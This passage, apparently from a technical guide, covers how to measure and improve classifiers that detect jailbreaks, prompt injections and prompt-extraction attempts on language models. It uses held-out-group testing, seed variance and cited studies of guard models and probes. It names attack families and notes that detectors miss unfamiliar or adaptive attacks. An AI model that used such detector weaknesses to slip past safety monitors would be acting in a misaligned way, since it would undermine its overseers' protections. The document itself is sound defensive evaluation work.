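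Noise, bias and variance correspond roughly to the unavoidable, approximation and estimation errors of the first section. The remedy depends on which is largest. More examples reduce variance, and a more flexible model reduces bias. Noise falls only if the classifier gets new information. For a classifier of adversarial inputs, that might be the earlier conversation or the model's reply, since a request that looks innocent alone may not look innocent in context.

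To estimate the value of more examples, the three researchers fitted a power law with a floor to each group's error, averaging over 50 random draws. When the model predicted who earned more than $50,000, the gap between men and women in the rate of missed high earners shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The fitted curves suggested that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave gaps of about 4 points in that rate and about 8 points in the false-positive rate. The researchers also looked for clusters with unusually large gaps, where new features might help most. Among managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men.

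They warn that noise and bias are hard to estimate. But the noise is the same for any two models that use the same features, so it cancels when a builder compares them on one group. A more important weakness for a team buying attacks is that random subsets shrink all the groups together, so the team can't tell from the curves whether a group gained from its own examples or from other groups' examples.

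Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, separated the two by varying the mix of groups as well as the total. Their formula is

loss on group g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p_g) + τ_g² · n^(−q_g) + δ_g

where n_g is the number of training examples from group g, n is the total from all groups, and δ_g is the group's floor. The remaining symbols are constants to fit. A large first term means that the group needs its own examples, while a large second term means that examples from anywhere will help. When Rolf and colleagues classified photographs of animals and vehicles, the second term was close to zero for both groups. For ratings of history and fantasy books, both terms mattered, and the total had the larger influence.

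If all groups are equally hard, the formula implies that rare groups should get more than their natural share of the training set. With p equal to 1, a group nine times as common as another should get only three times as many examples.

The fitted constants were unstable, though. Rolf and colleagues drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews and used each to recommend the genre mix for a new collection. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82% for a new set of 40,000 reviews, but stayed below 5% for a set no larger than the pilot.

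The formula also assumes that extra examples never do harm. In a collection of skin images from several studies, leaving out the largest study, which had 7,401 of the 16,965 images, raised the AUROC on the others from 0.890 to 0.905. All of that study's images were benign, so removing it also changed the balance of labels. The formula's first term grows without limit as n_g approaches zero, so it can't predict the error on a group with no training examples. A team can use the formula to help divide its budget among known attack families, but only removing groups can give a rough estimate of how much a new family would help.

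### Experiments that trade volume for variety

The cleanest recent experiment with a fixed amount of training data is on detecting fake speech. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) varied the number of source datasets and the number of speech generators used to make the fakes. They ran each condition three times and tested on 10 datasets not used in training. Training on an eighth of the data from each of 8 sources consistently beat training on all the data from one. When they varied the generators, the best overall result came from 16 generators with 2,500 fakes each, the same total as the full 40,000 from a single generator.

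More sources lowered the error at the best possible threshold but could reduce accuracy at a fixed one, while more generators mostly improved accuracy at the fixed threshold. A team that reports only AUROC could therefore miss some of the benefit of new groups, or see a benefit that doesn't appear at its deployed threshold.

Huang and colleagues then pooled 12 existing datasets, totaling 6,400 hours of speech. Training on the full pool gave an average error of 3.29%. Capping each combination of source and generator at 500 fakes reduced the pool to about 200 hours and the error to 2.77%. Raising the cap to 2,500 lowered the error to 2.69%, and raising it to 12,500 brought no further gain. The lowest error, 2.34%, came from keeping all the data but giving large groups less weight in training, so the surplus examples had some value once they no longer dominated.

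Work on fake images suggests the same conclusion, though one result is ambiguous. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) subsampled 50 sources of real photographs equally and made artificial fakes from them. Performance levelled off at around 5,000 photographs, or roughly 100 per source. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) added about 14 million images from a single dataset, ScaleDF, to 2.3 million face forgeries, and detection of deepfakes fell by 4.9% in relative terms. Whether this counts as adding volume without variety depends on whether the team groups images by dataset or by method, because ScaleDF contains fakes from 102 different methods.

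The evidence on language-model attacks is thinner and more mixed. *TRIDENT* (2025) disguised one set of harmful instructions with either a single jailbreak tactic or varied ones, and models trained on the varied version were the safest. Using the same instructions is a good control, but the study trained the language model itself to refuse instead of training a separate classifier. *GuardNet* (2026) did train a classifier, and stronger safeguards against overfitting on the same data raised its F1 by only 0.048. The paper credits later progress to more diverse data, but the new datasets also added examples, so that comparison can't separate coverage from volume.

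*AttentionSwitch* (2026) found almost no benefit from variety in the training data. Its method adjusts parts of a language model to make it reject attacks. The model rejected 96.44% of attacks after training on plain harmful requests alone and 96.58% after training on three families. It rejected 98.32% after training on human-written jailbreaks alone, but also refused slightly more harmless requests. The underlying model may already have represented the disguised requests much like the plain ones, in which case training on more families would add little.

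## Testing on groups held out of training

The hypothetical team has used the same 10 held-out groups for every comparison, so its 22% miss rate depends partly on which 10 it picked. Leave-one-group-out testing holds out each group in turn, so the result doesn't depend on a single choice of groups.

### The procedure

1. Sort the attacks into groups and merge any that overlap, as in the previous section.
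2. Set aside all the attacks from one group.
3. Train a new classifier on the other groups, and choose its settings without using the group set aside.
4. Set the threshold on benign traffic, at the stated false-positive rate.
5. Measure the miss rate on the group set aside.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every group, and average the miss rates with equal weight on each group.
7. Train one more classifier on most of the attacks from every group, then compare it with the earlier classifiers on the remaining attacks, which none of them has seen.

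The last step is to compute the gap, which is the miss rate on a group's attacks when the group is unfamiliar minus the miss rate on the same attacks when the group is familiar. Measuring both rates on the same attacks controls for difficulty, as in the first section.

Holding out each group in turn takes one training run per group, plus one for the comparison. This is easy for a linear probe, which trains in minutes, but 51 runs of a guard model may take too much compute. The team could instead hold out its 50 groups in five batches of 10, which takes six runs. Each classifier then learns from 40 groups instead of 49, so the miss rate will probably come out slightly too high. If misses are as correlated within groups as the previous section assumed, testing on 50 groups instead of 10 cuts the standard error from about 3 points to 1.3. The team should also check the miss rate for each group,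 because the average can be tolerable even if the classifier misses almost everything in one group.

### Thresholds and settings

Adjusting anything on the held-out group lets information about that group into the classifier. This mistake is easy to make with the threshold. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some held-out datasets to 0.73 on another, so tuning it for each dataset would have overstated how well the classifier works on new ones. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes the Gate AI evaluation, which avoids this by fixing one threshold at a low false-positive rate and then checking whether it still works on held-out datasets.

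The benign examples used to set the threshold should also be separate from those used to measure false positives. *Beyond AUROC* removes any overlap between the two sets. *Passing the Test You Trained On* uses one set for both, which favours the detectors, as its author points out.

Holding out benign sources also helps. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a probe trained on emails from the energy company Enron wrongly flagged 0.8% of new Enron emails. When the whole Enron collection was left out of training, the probe wrongly flagged 17.4%.

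The same care applies to settings such as the learning rate, the length of training or the layer that a probe reads. The standard comparison of ways to choose them comes from image classification. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained classifiers on several kinds of picture and tested them on a kind they had not seen, such as cartoons. With ordinary training, the average accuracy over seven datasets depended on how they chose the settings:

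- 67.0% when they validated on spare examples from the training groups
- 63.8% when they held out each training group in turn, picked the settings with the best average, and retrained on all the training groups
- 68.9% when they validated on the test group itself, which they don't consider a valid way to report results

Holding out training groups matches the real task most closely, but it came last. Most of its disadvantage came from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which the relation between image and label changes from group to group. Without that dataset, the first two averages are 69.5% and 68.7%.

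Choosing settings on the test group can greatly inflate a method's score. One method designed for unfamiliar groups scored 70.2% on Colored MNIST when its settings were chosen using the test group, but 51.8% when they were chosen using held-back training examples.

Holding out groups twice, once for testing and once for choosing settings, takes many training runs. If the invented team tried 20 combinations of settings, it would need 49,000 runs, or half as many if it reused the runs that leave out the same pair of groups. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts are Domain Generalizable Learners* (2022) needed 61 experiments over five image datasets for this kind of selection, and says that recent methods had rarely used it because it takes so much computation. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tries an option that takes fewer runs, which is to reserve one group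 for choosing settings and never train or test on it.

### Holding out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity used leave-one-group-out testing on classifiers that detect attacks, treating each dataset as a group. The benchmark combines 18 public datasets, or 17 once two similar ones are merged. They contain about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% are malicious (harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract hidden information). The main classifier is a linear probe that reads the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the user's message.

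Fomin first used five-fold cross-validation, which shuffles all the examples together, trains on four fifths of them and tests on the rest, five times. The AUROC was 0.996, and it was 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide. When Fomin held each dataset out of training in turn, the AUROC fell to 0.912.

The loss varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one general collection of prompt injections, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. The two tests drew different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little. Among datasets of plain harmful requests, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench when each was held out.

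The AUROC of 0.912 also overstates how well the probe performs at false-positive rates a busy service could accept. With the threshold set to flag 3% of prompts in the held-out benign datasets, the probe caught 56% of jailbreaks and 60% of injections hidden in third-party material. At 0.4%, it caught about 20% of each.

Part of the drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes to calculate the AUROC. An attack scored by one probe can rank below a benign prompt scored by another just because the probes' scales differ. But ranking was also poor within some datasets. On BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, tables and code, the AUROC was 0.655.

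### Did larger models do better?

Fomin repeated the test with probes on other models. The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model that the probe reads | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC with datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
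| Llama 3.3 70B (partial test) | not run | 0.910 |

Cross-validation can't distinguish these models, since even the smallest scores almost perfectly. Their scores differ a lot on held-out datasets, even though every probe was trained on the same prompts. The Qwen probes are therefore model-limited on held-out datasets, by the definitions in the first section.

It is much less clear that size is the reason. The biggest improvement in the table, 0.067, is between Qwen 4B and Llama 8B, which differ in family as well as size. Within a family, doubling the size of Qwen added 0.016, and making Llama almost nine times larger added nothing. Differences in pretraining could explain this pattern at least as well as the number of parameters. Two comparisons within families are too few to settle this. The 70B test was also incomplete, with no matching cross-validation and only 299 of the roughly 10,000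 attacks in one dataset.

The order of the models also depends on the measure. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the probe on Gemma 27B correctly classified 68.3% of held-out prompts, compared with 81.8% for Llama 8B and about 83% for Llama 70B. Gemma's probe ranked attacks above benign prompts slightly better than the 8B probe did, but many of its scores fell on the wrong side of the threshold.

The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of model. On Llama 8B, held-out accuracy ranged from 71.6% at layer 19 to 82.3% at layer 27. Layers were selected by their results on the held-out datasets, so the figures in the table are probably a little too high. This bias is probably small compared with the gap, because there were only a few layers to choose from.

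When Fomin replaced the linear probe on Llama 8B with a small neural network on the same activations, the held-out AUROC fell from 0.912 to 0.841. The extra capacity apparently made the probe fit the training datasets more closely.

No model was reliably better on every dataset, either. The Llama 8B probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections in the output of software tools, while the Qwen 2B probe caught none. The 70B probe caught 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on the layer. A probe's average over several datasets is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on an unfamiliar one.

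### Shortcuts and attempted repairs

One possible cause of the gap is that the probes learned to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts, so for those 11 any feature that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. For example, a probe could learn to classify prompts formatted as emails as benign because all the Enron emails are benign.

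Fomin trained a linear classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the activations of Llama 8B and 96.6% of the time using the features of a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in which each number ideally stands for one concept. These results show that a probe could identify the datasets, but they don't prove that it does so when it classifies attacks.

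To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin trained a probe on the autoencoder's features and measured how much of each feature's weight survives when a dataset is missing:

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

Here w_j is the weight of feature j after training on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight after training without dataset i. An r_j near 1 means the weight doesn't depend on any one dataset. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if r_j was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 met this definition on Llama 8B and 22 on Gemma 27B. The Llama figure would be 7 with a cutoff of 0.3 and 28 with a cutoff of 0.7. Six of the 14 separated attacks from benign prompts well overall, so checking how often each feature appears in attacks would have missed them.

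This measure doesn't distinguish a shortcut from missing coverage. If only one dataset contains a real technique, a feature that detects the technique will lose its weight when that dataset is absent, just as a feature that detects the dataset's formatting will. Deleting all 14 features also changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets by only 0.001, because the remaining features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

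The paper then tries seven repairs. All but the last used Llama 8B.

| Repair | Change in the overall held-out result (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Training against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
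| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and benign prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Deleting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma 27B | +0.7 |

Removing the 16 directions raised detection by 21.4 points on a dataset of email injections and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset seem to carry some of the information that identifies attacks, so removing them can weaken detection.

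Fomin tuned these repairs only moderately, so better versions might do more. But all seven reuse the same prompts and the same underlying model. Their failure suggests that a team can't easily solve the problem by reweighting, but it doesn't show whether new data or a better model would help.

Single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap. On five datasets that mix attacks and benign prompts, held-out accuracy was 12.5 points below cross-validation. That figure excludes BIPIA, which is 95% attacks and would raise the gap to 41.1 points. However, the probes still trained on the single-class datasets, and shortcuts learned there could have lowered their accuracy on the mixed ones.

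The results also depend on how similar the datasets are, which Fomin checked by holding out whole categories of attack. Detection of plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when AdvBench and HarmBench were both absent, but detection of jailbreaks and indirect injections fell by only about a point. Some prompts (10.5%) appeared in more than one dataset. All of these were benign, so they probably made the held-out false-positive rates slightly too low.

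### Holding out red-teamers and sources

Cunningham and colleagues tested the Constitutional Classifiers probe on about 7,000 exchanges, all from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe.

That is a low rate at a strict threshold, but the paper gives no matching figure for familiar red-teamers, so we can't calculate the gap between the two groups. New people also don't always bring new techniques, since two red-teamers can easily find the same trick. The researchers combined a probe with a guard model and used test-set results to choose the weights, which makes the combined result slightly optimistic. Equal weights did almost as well, so the bias is probably small.

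*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares jailbreak detectors and shows more directly how much the model can matter when the groups stay fixed. The researchers collected attacks from nine public sources. In one test, they mixed the sources and split the examples at random. In another, they trained on four sources and tested on the other five. The three classifiers in the table are a linear classifier that counts words and word pairs, the small pretrained model DeBERTa-v3, and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

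| Classifier | Miss rate with mixed sources | Miss rate on new sources | False-positive rate on new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 4.5% | 73% | about 7% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 4.5% | 52% | about 19% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.9% | 34% | about 21% |

A smaller training set can't explain these drops, because the one for the test on new sources was slightly larger. The choice of model clearly made a difference, but it's hard to say how much, because the pretrained models caught more attacks and also flagged far more benign prompts (last column, calculated from the paper's other figures). At equal false-positive rates, the differences between models would probably be smaller. The test on new sources has only 100 benign prompts, too few to set a strict threshold.

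Majhi and colleagues also report a version of Gemma trained on a mixture of all nine sources. Its F1 on the five test sources was 0.997, compared with 0.795 for the version that hadn't trained on them. The mixed training set came from the same pool as the test prompts and may contain many of them, so the higher score is only weak evidence that the five sources aren't unusually hard for Gemma once it has trained on them. F1 is also a poor measure here, because 97% of the test prompts are attacks and a classifier that flagged everything would score 0.985. Another model, Mamba-130M, caught 97.5% of attacks from the five sources, but it seems to have trained on the mixture too, and it flagged 42 of the 100 benign prompts.

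The misses on new sources were often made with high confidence. In a pipeline whose first stage was another classifier based on word counts, 72% of these attacks scored as so clearly benign that the pipeline would not have passed them to its larger model. A cascade can therefore lose the benefit of a better second stage on the groups where it needs one.

A detector may have trained on examples from a public benchmark, so the benchmark isn't automatically a held-out group. *Passing the Test You Trained On* evaluated 15 released prompt-injection detectors, each at a 1% false-positive rate. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents using tools. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Across all 15 detectors, the rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated. The detectors differ in both data and design,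 so the comparison doesn't show which matters more, but it shows that a team needs to check a detector's training data before treating a benchmark as new to it.

Performance doesn't always drop much on held-out groups. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a classifier for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was held out of both training and validation, the classifier still caught 99.98% of attacks on average, with no false positives. However, all four families share one narrow goal, which may make them easy to generalise between. The benign prompts for training and testing also came from the same collection, so a classifier could get the same score by learning to recognise that collection and flagging everything else. Ruling this out would require testing on harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

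*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found a much larger drop in simulated intrusion detection. Recall for tuned rules fell from 0.85 on the attack types available during tuning to 0.22 on ten types written afterwards.

### How to read the gap

Suppose the invented team now runs the comparison for its original 10 held-out groups. It trains a second guard model on the same 20,000 attacks plus 250 from each of the 10 groups, then tests both models on the remaining 2,500 attacks from those groups. The first model misses 22% and the second misses 6%. The 10 groups are therefore only slightly harder than the other 40, where the miss rate was 4.8%. The other 16 percentage points of the first model's miss rate come from not having trained on these groups.

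With a gap this large, too few total training attacks cannot be the only problem. The 20,000 attacks were enough for a fairly low miss rate on familiar groups. The earlier subsampling experiment also supports this conclusion, since removing attacks from every group barely raised the miss rate on unfamiliar ones.

The gap doesn't by itself show that the classifier needs more training groups. The second model shows that examples from a group help with other attacks from the same group, but not whether they help with attacks from groups the classifier still hasn't seen. To estimate that, the team has to vary the number of training groups and keep the test groups fixed. The experiment in the previous section did this, and the results suggested that coverage is a limit.

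A weak model could produce the same gap, because better pretraining can also reduce the error on unfamiliar groups. Fomin's probes may be an example, since they performed almost identically in cross-validation but quite differently on held-out datasets. The invented classifier could easily be limited by both its training coverage and its model. To find out, the team would have to train another model on the same 40 groups and see how far the 22% error falls.

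If the gap is small, the team should first check for duplicates, near-identical groups and benign examples that are too easy to recognise. If none of these explains the small gap and the miss rate is high on both familiar and unfamiliar groups, adding new groups is unlikely to be the main remedy. The team should look at the learning curve, the labels and the model instead.

An adaptive attacker, who can test an attack on the classifier and adjust it, will probably get through more often than the held-out miss rate suggests, because nobody revised the held-out attacks after seeing how this classifier responded.

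## Variation between training seeds

If the hypothetical team trained its guard model again on the same 20,000 attacks, the miss rate would probably change slightly. Training uses random numbers, for example to shuffle the examples and to set the starting values of newly added weights. A number called the seed determines these random numbers, so training with several seeds shows how much the result varies by chance.

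### Three sources of variation

Seed variance is the spread in results between training runs that differ only in their random numbers. A different sample of training examples or groups would also produce a different classifier. The test set adds noise too, because two equally good classifiers will usually score differently on any particular 2,000 attacks.

Each source needs its own measurement:

- For seed variance, train the same model on the same data with at least five seeds and compare the results on one test set.
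- For the draw of training data, pick new groups for every run, for example by drawing 40 times with replacement from the 40 training groups. Resampling single attacks would miss most of this variation. The runs also differ in their seeds, so subtract the seed variance. The estimate is rough, because each draw leaves out about 36% of the groups.
- For the test set, calculate a confidence interval clustered by group. With groups of equal size, the standard error is the standard deviation of the groups' miss rates divided by the square root of the number of groups.

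Suppose the miss rates of the 10 held-out groups have a standard deviation of 9.4 points. The standard error of the 22% average is then 3.0 points, in line with the earlier estimate. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, cites work in which clustered standard errors were more than three times the usual ones. The 95% interval runs from about 15% to 29%, using the t-distribution (2.26 standard errors each way instead of 1.96) because there are so few groups. This interval is still approximate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

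Test-set noise can be large. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, divided a pool of prompts into training and test sets in three different ways. One of their detectors was an off-the-shelf product that they never retrained, so only the 149 prompts in its test set changed. Its detection rate at 5% false positives still had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across the three splits.

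Training with different seeds and scoring every run on the same test set doesn't isolate seed variance either. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their seeds. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points on the test images, but an estimated standard deviation of only 0.033 points on new images of the same kind. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test images were 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

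Jordan's estimate of the true variance is

n/(n − 1) · (R − (1/n²) · Σ v_j)

For a miss rate, R is the variance of the overall rate between runs, n is the number of test attacks, and v_j is the variance between runs on attack j alone, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. If a run that missed one attack were no more likely than other runs to miss a different attack, the sum would account for all of R, and the true variance would be zero.

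The table applies this to five runs of the invented guard model, tested on 2,000 attacks from familiar groups and 5,000 from held-out groups. It assumes that two of the five runs miss each disputed attack, so v_j is 0.3 for each.

| Five runs (invented) | Same-group test | Held-out-group test |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate | 4.8% | 22% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.30 points | 1.50 points |
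| Standard deviation expected from independent misses | 0.26 points | 0.35 points |
| Estimated true standard deviation | 0.15 points | 1.46 points |
| Attacks that every run misses | 3.0% | 14% |
| Attacks that only some runs miss | 4.5% | 20% |

The runs perform almost equally well on familiar groups, but they do differ on the held-out ones. The formula treats the attacks as independent draws, so the 1.46-point figure applies to these 10 groups and might not hold for others.

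### Comparing two settings

A difference in results between two data sizes or two models is weak evidence of a real effect unless it exceeds the spread between runs. If each setting has k runs and the standard deviation between runs is s, the standard error of the difference between two settings' averages is s√(2/k).

In the subsampling experiment, cutting every group from 500 attacks to 125 raised the miss rate on held-out groups from 22% to 24%. With one run per setting and a spread of 1.5 points between seeds, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points, so the 2-point rise could easily be due to chance. Five runs per setting would reduce the standard error to 0.95 points. The 14-point gap between 40 groups of 125 and 10 groups of 500 is much too large for seed variation to explain. This standard error covers only seed variation, and the choice of groups and the finite test set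 add to the uncertainty.

The spread between seeds can differ greatly between models, so a team comparing two models should measure it for both rather than choose between them on one run of each. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early pretrained language model, 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The estimated true standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one.

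Kramár and colleagues made the most thorough measurements on probes, training every probe design with 100 seeds. For the typical design, the seed with the lowest validation loss had a test loss (the weighted average of error rates described in the first section) only 0.003 lower than the median seed's. The gap between the simple linear probe and the best design was nearly 0.04, more than ten times as large.

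They also tested whether one design was really better than another by repeatedly resampling the seeds of both, picking each design's seed with the lowest validation loss, and comparing the test losses. Their chosen design beat the linear probes in every resample, but it beat a design found by automated search in only 51% of them. This procedure holds the training data and test set fixed, so it accounts only for variance between seeds.

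Automated searches try so many designs that they are especially likely to select one that scored well because of a lucky seed. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early improvement in their search came partly from lucky seeds, and they began averaging over several seeds to reduce the problem.

### When runs disagree about unfamiliar groups

Variation between seeds can show that the training data don't determine how the model treats held-out groups. This is the case when runs give similar results on familiar groups but different results on held-out ones. Several rules fit the data about equally well, and the seed determines which one the model learns.

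The classic demonstration of variation between training seeds is McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples similar to the training data. But on pairs of sentences that use the same words and swap the subject and object, such as who visited whom, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

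McCoy and colleagues suggest two remedies, which are training data that represent more kinds of sentence and a model with a stronger built-in bias toward some rules over others. Disagreement between seeds therefore doesn't by itself show whether a team should change the data or the model.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in several other fields. Across 50 trained copies of an image classifier, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary test photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. Ten trained copies of an eye disease classifier also varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set.

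A small subgroup will show a larger spread between seeds just because it is small. D'Amour and colleagues checked for this in a classifier of skin conditions by shuffling the skin-type labels and measuring the spread in the resulting random subgroups. Chance was a plausible explanation for the unusually large spread in one skin type (p = 0.29), but less plausible for another (p = 0.03). A team can run the same check on a classifier of adversarial inputs by shuffling the attack-family labels.

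Training runs with similar overall accuracy can still disagree on many individual inputs. On photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, the accuracy of the 50 image classifiers had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, yet a typical pair gave different answers on 51% of the images. For a larger classifier with much more pretraining, a typical pair disagreed on 25%. Better pretraining may therefore determine some answers that the training data don't. The invented team should compare its runs attack by attack, as in the last two rows of the table.

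The evidence on attack classifiers is thinner. Akinrele and Gowda retrained the small language model DeBERTa on each of their three splits. At 5% false positives, its detection rate averaged 94.5% on familiar sources, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. On a held-out set that mixed injections with harmless prompts containing suspicious words, it averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 37 points, so the best of the three runs must have caught at least 81% of the attacks and the worst at most 27%. But each run had different training prompts, so the seed may not be the main cause of the variation.

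Unfamiliar data don't always produce a large spread between seeds. DeBERTa was consistently poor on the other two held-out sets, where average detection was 52% and 29%, with standard deviations of only 2.6 and 4.8 points.

Kramár and colleagues can't determine whether probes agree more on familiar attacks, because all of their test sets differ from the training data. Their results do show that one design trained on one dataset can produce very different classifiers depending on the seed. For one high-variance design, the median seed had a test loss of 0.076, the seed chosen on validation data had 0.045, and the best of the 100 seeds on the test data had 0.022. The last figure is optimistic because that seed was chosen by its test loss. Even so, the design and dataset could apparently produce a good classifier, and choosing the seed on validation data achieved only part of the possible improvement.

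### Errors that every run shares

When all the runs miss the same attacks, a different seed won't help. The training data may not cover those attacks, the model may be too limited, or the labels may be wrong. McCoy and colleagues found both shared errors and disagreement among 100 runs. No run got more than 4% right on pairs that turned a passive sentence into an active one with the roles reversed. All the runs also got the same 526 wrong out of 9,815 test examples that resembled the training data, though some of those 526 arguably had the wrong label.

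The team can start by checking the labels of the attacks that every run misses, since this takes little work. If the labels are right, the team can add attacks from the affected groups to the training set, or change the model, and see which change removes the misses.

Training settings can also cause errors that runs with different seeds share. On a collection of public datasets, the linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained had a median AUROC of 0.81, while a logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.94. They attribute this gap to settings tuned for much larger probes. Picking the best of 100 seeds for each dataset raised the linear probe's AUROC by only about 0.014, so even a very large number of seeds would not have closed the gap. Agreement between runs, considered alone, might have been mistaken for evidence that the linear design was at fault.

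### Estimating the shared part

Ensembling, which averages the scores of several runs, can separate the error that the runs share from the error due to seeds. The separation is exact for squared error, which is the squared difference between the classifier's score and the label y, where y is 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign input.

Let s be the score that one run gives an input, and let m be the average score over all possible seeds. The expected squared error of one run is

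E[(s − y)²] = (m − y)² + Var(s)

There is no cross term because s − m averages to zero. Averaging K independent runs leaves m unchanged and divides the variance by K. Now average over all the test inputs, and call the first term S (for shared) and the second V:

E1 = S + V

EK = S + V/K

Subtracting the second line from the first removes S and gives

V = (E1 − EK)/(1 − 1/K)

Suppose the hypothetical team's five runs have an average squared error of 0.110 on the held-out-group test, and averaging their scores reduces the error to 0.090. Then V, the variance between seeds, is 0.020/0.8 = 0.025, and S, the error that ensembling can't remove, is 0.110 − 0.025 = 0.085. An ensemble of any size could remove at most 0.025, or 23% of a single run's average error, and five runs already remove four fifths of that.

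The calculation isn't exact for miss rates, because a miss depends on which side of a threshold the score falls. Suppose 40% of runs miss each attack in one half of the test set and 60% miss each attack in the other half. A single run misses 50% of attacks on average, and so does a majority vote of five runs, which misses about 32% of the first half and 68% of the second. The formula would give V = 0, even though two runs disagree on 48% of the attacks. Averaging also changes the distribution of scores, so the team has to reset the ensemble's threshold to give the same false-positive rate before comparing miss rates.

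V can be low even when the team has too little data. All five runs learn from the same training set, so any error caused by an unlucky or incomplete draw of groups is counted in S. Linear probes are an extreme case. Jordan found that a regularised linear classifier varied by less than 0.01 points between seeds, because training always converges to nearly the same weights, as it would even on a tiny dataset.

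Seed variance was also a poor guide to how much data was missing in another of Jordan's experiments, this time with neural networks. Removing 80% of the training images lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%, and so did keeping all the images but no longer training on randomly altered copies of them. The variance between seeds was 3.5 times as large in the second case, even though no images had been removed.

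The team can include variation due to data by repeating the ensemble calculation with a new draw of groups for every run. If V rises from 0.025 to 0.045, about 0.020 of the error comes from which groups were in the training set.

### Combining a probe and a guard model

Changing the kind of classifier can reveal errors that retraining with new seeds would not. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with two guard models of different sizes, all trained on the same distribution of exchanges. The probe and the larger guard model agreed less on how to rank jailbreak attempts from red-teamers absent from the training data than the two guard models did. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger guard model let far fewer attacks through than either did alone, while combining the two guard models brought only a modest improvement.

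If gaps in the training data had caused all of the errors, the probe and the guard model should have made mostly the same ones. At least some of each classifier's misses therefore seem to depend on its design or on the model it is built on. The experiment can't separate those two causes, because the probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 while the guard models are fine-tuned from smaller models. Cunningham and colleagues also don't compare the combination of probe and guard model with two copies of the same guard model trained from different seeds, so some of the benefit may come from averaging.

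## Changing the model while the data stay fixed

The hypothetical team knows that training on more groups lowers its 22% miss rate on held-out groups, but not how much a better model would lower it with the 40 groups the team already has. To find out, the team has to train other models on the same 20,000 attacks.

### A controlled comparison

Suppose the team's guard model has 4 billion parameters, and the same family of pretrained models includes versions with 1 billion and 16 billion. The team fine-tunes all three on the same examples. It stays within one family because models from different families also differ in their pretraining text and methods, which could also cause a gain. It uses three sizes because two can't show whether a gain is part of a trend.

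Each model size needs its own training settings. A learning rate that suits a small model can be too high for a large one, so copying the 4-billion model's settings would put the other two at a disadvantage. A linear probe at Google DeepMind, for example, did badly with settings meant for much larger probes. The team should put the same effort into tuning each size and choose the settings using some of its training groups, never the 10 test groups.

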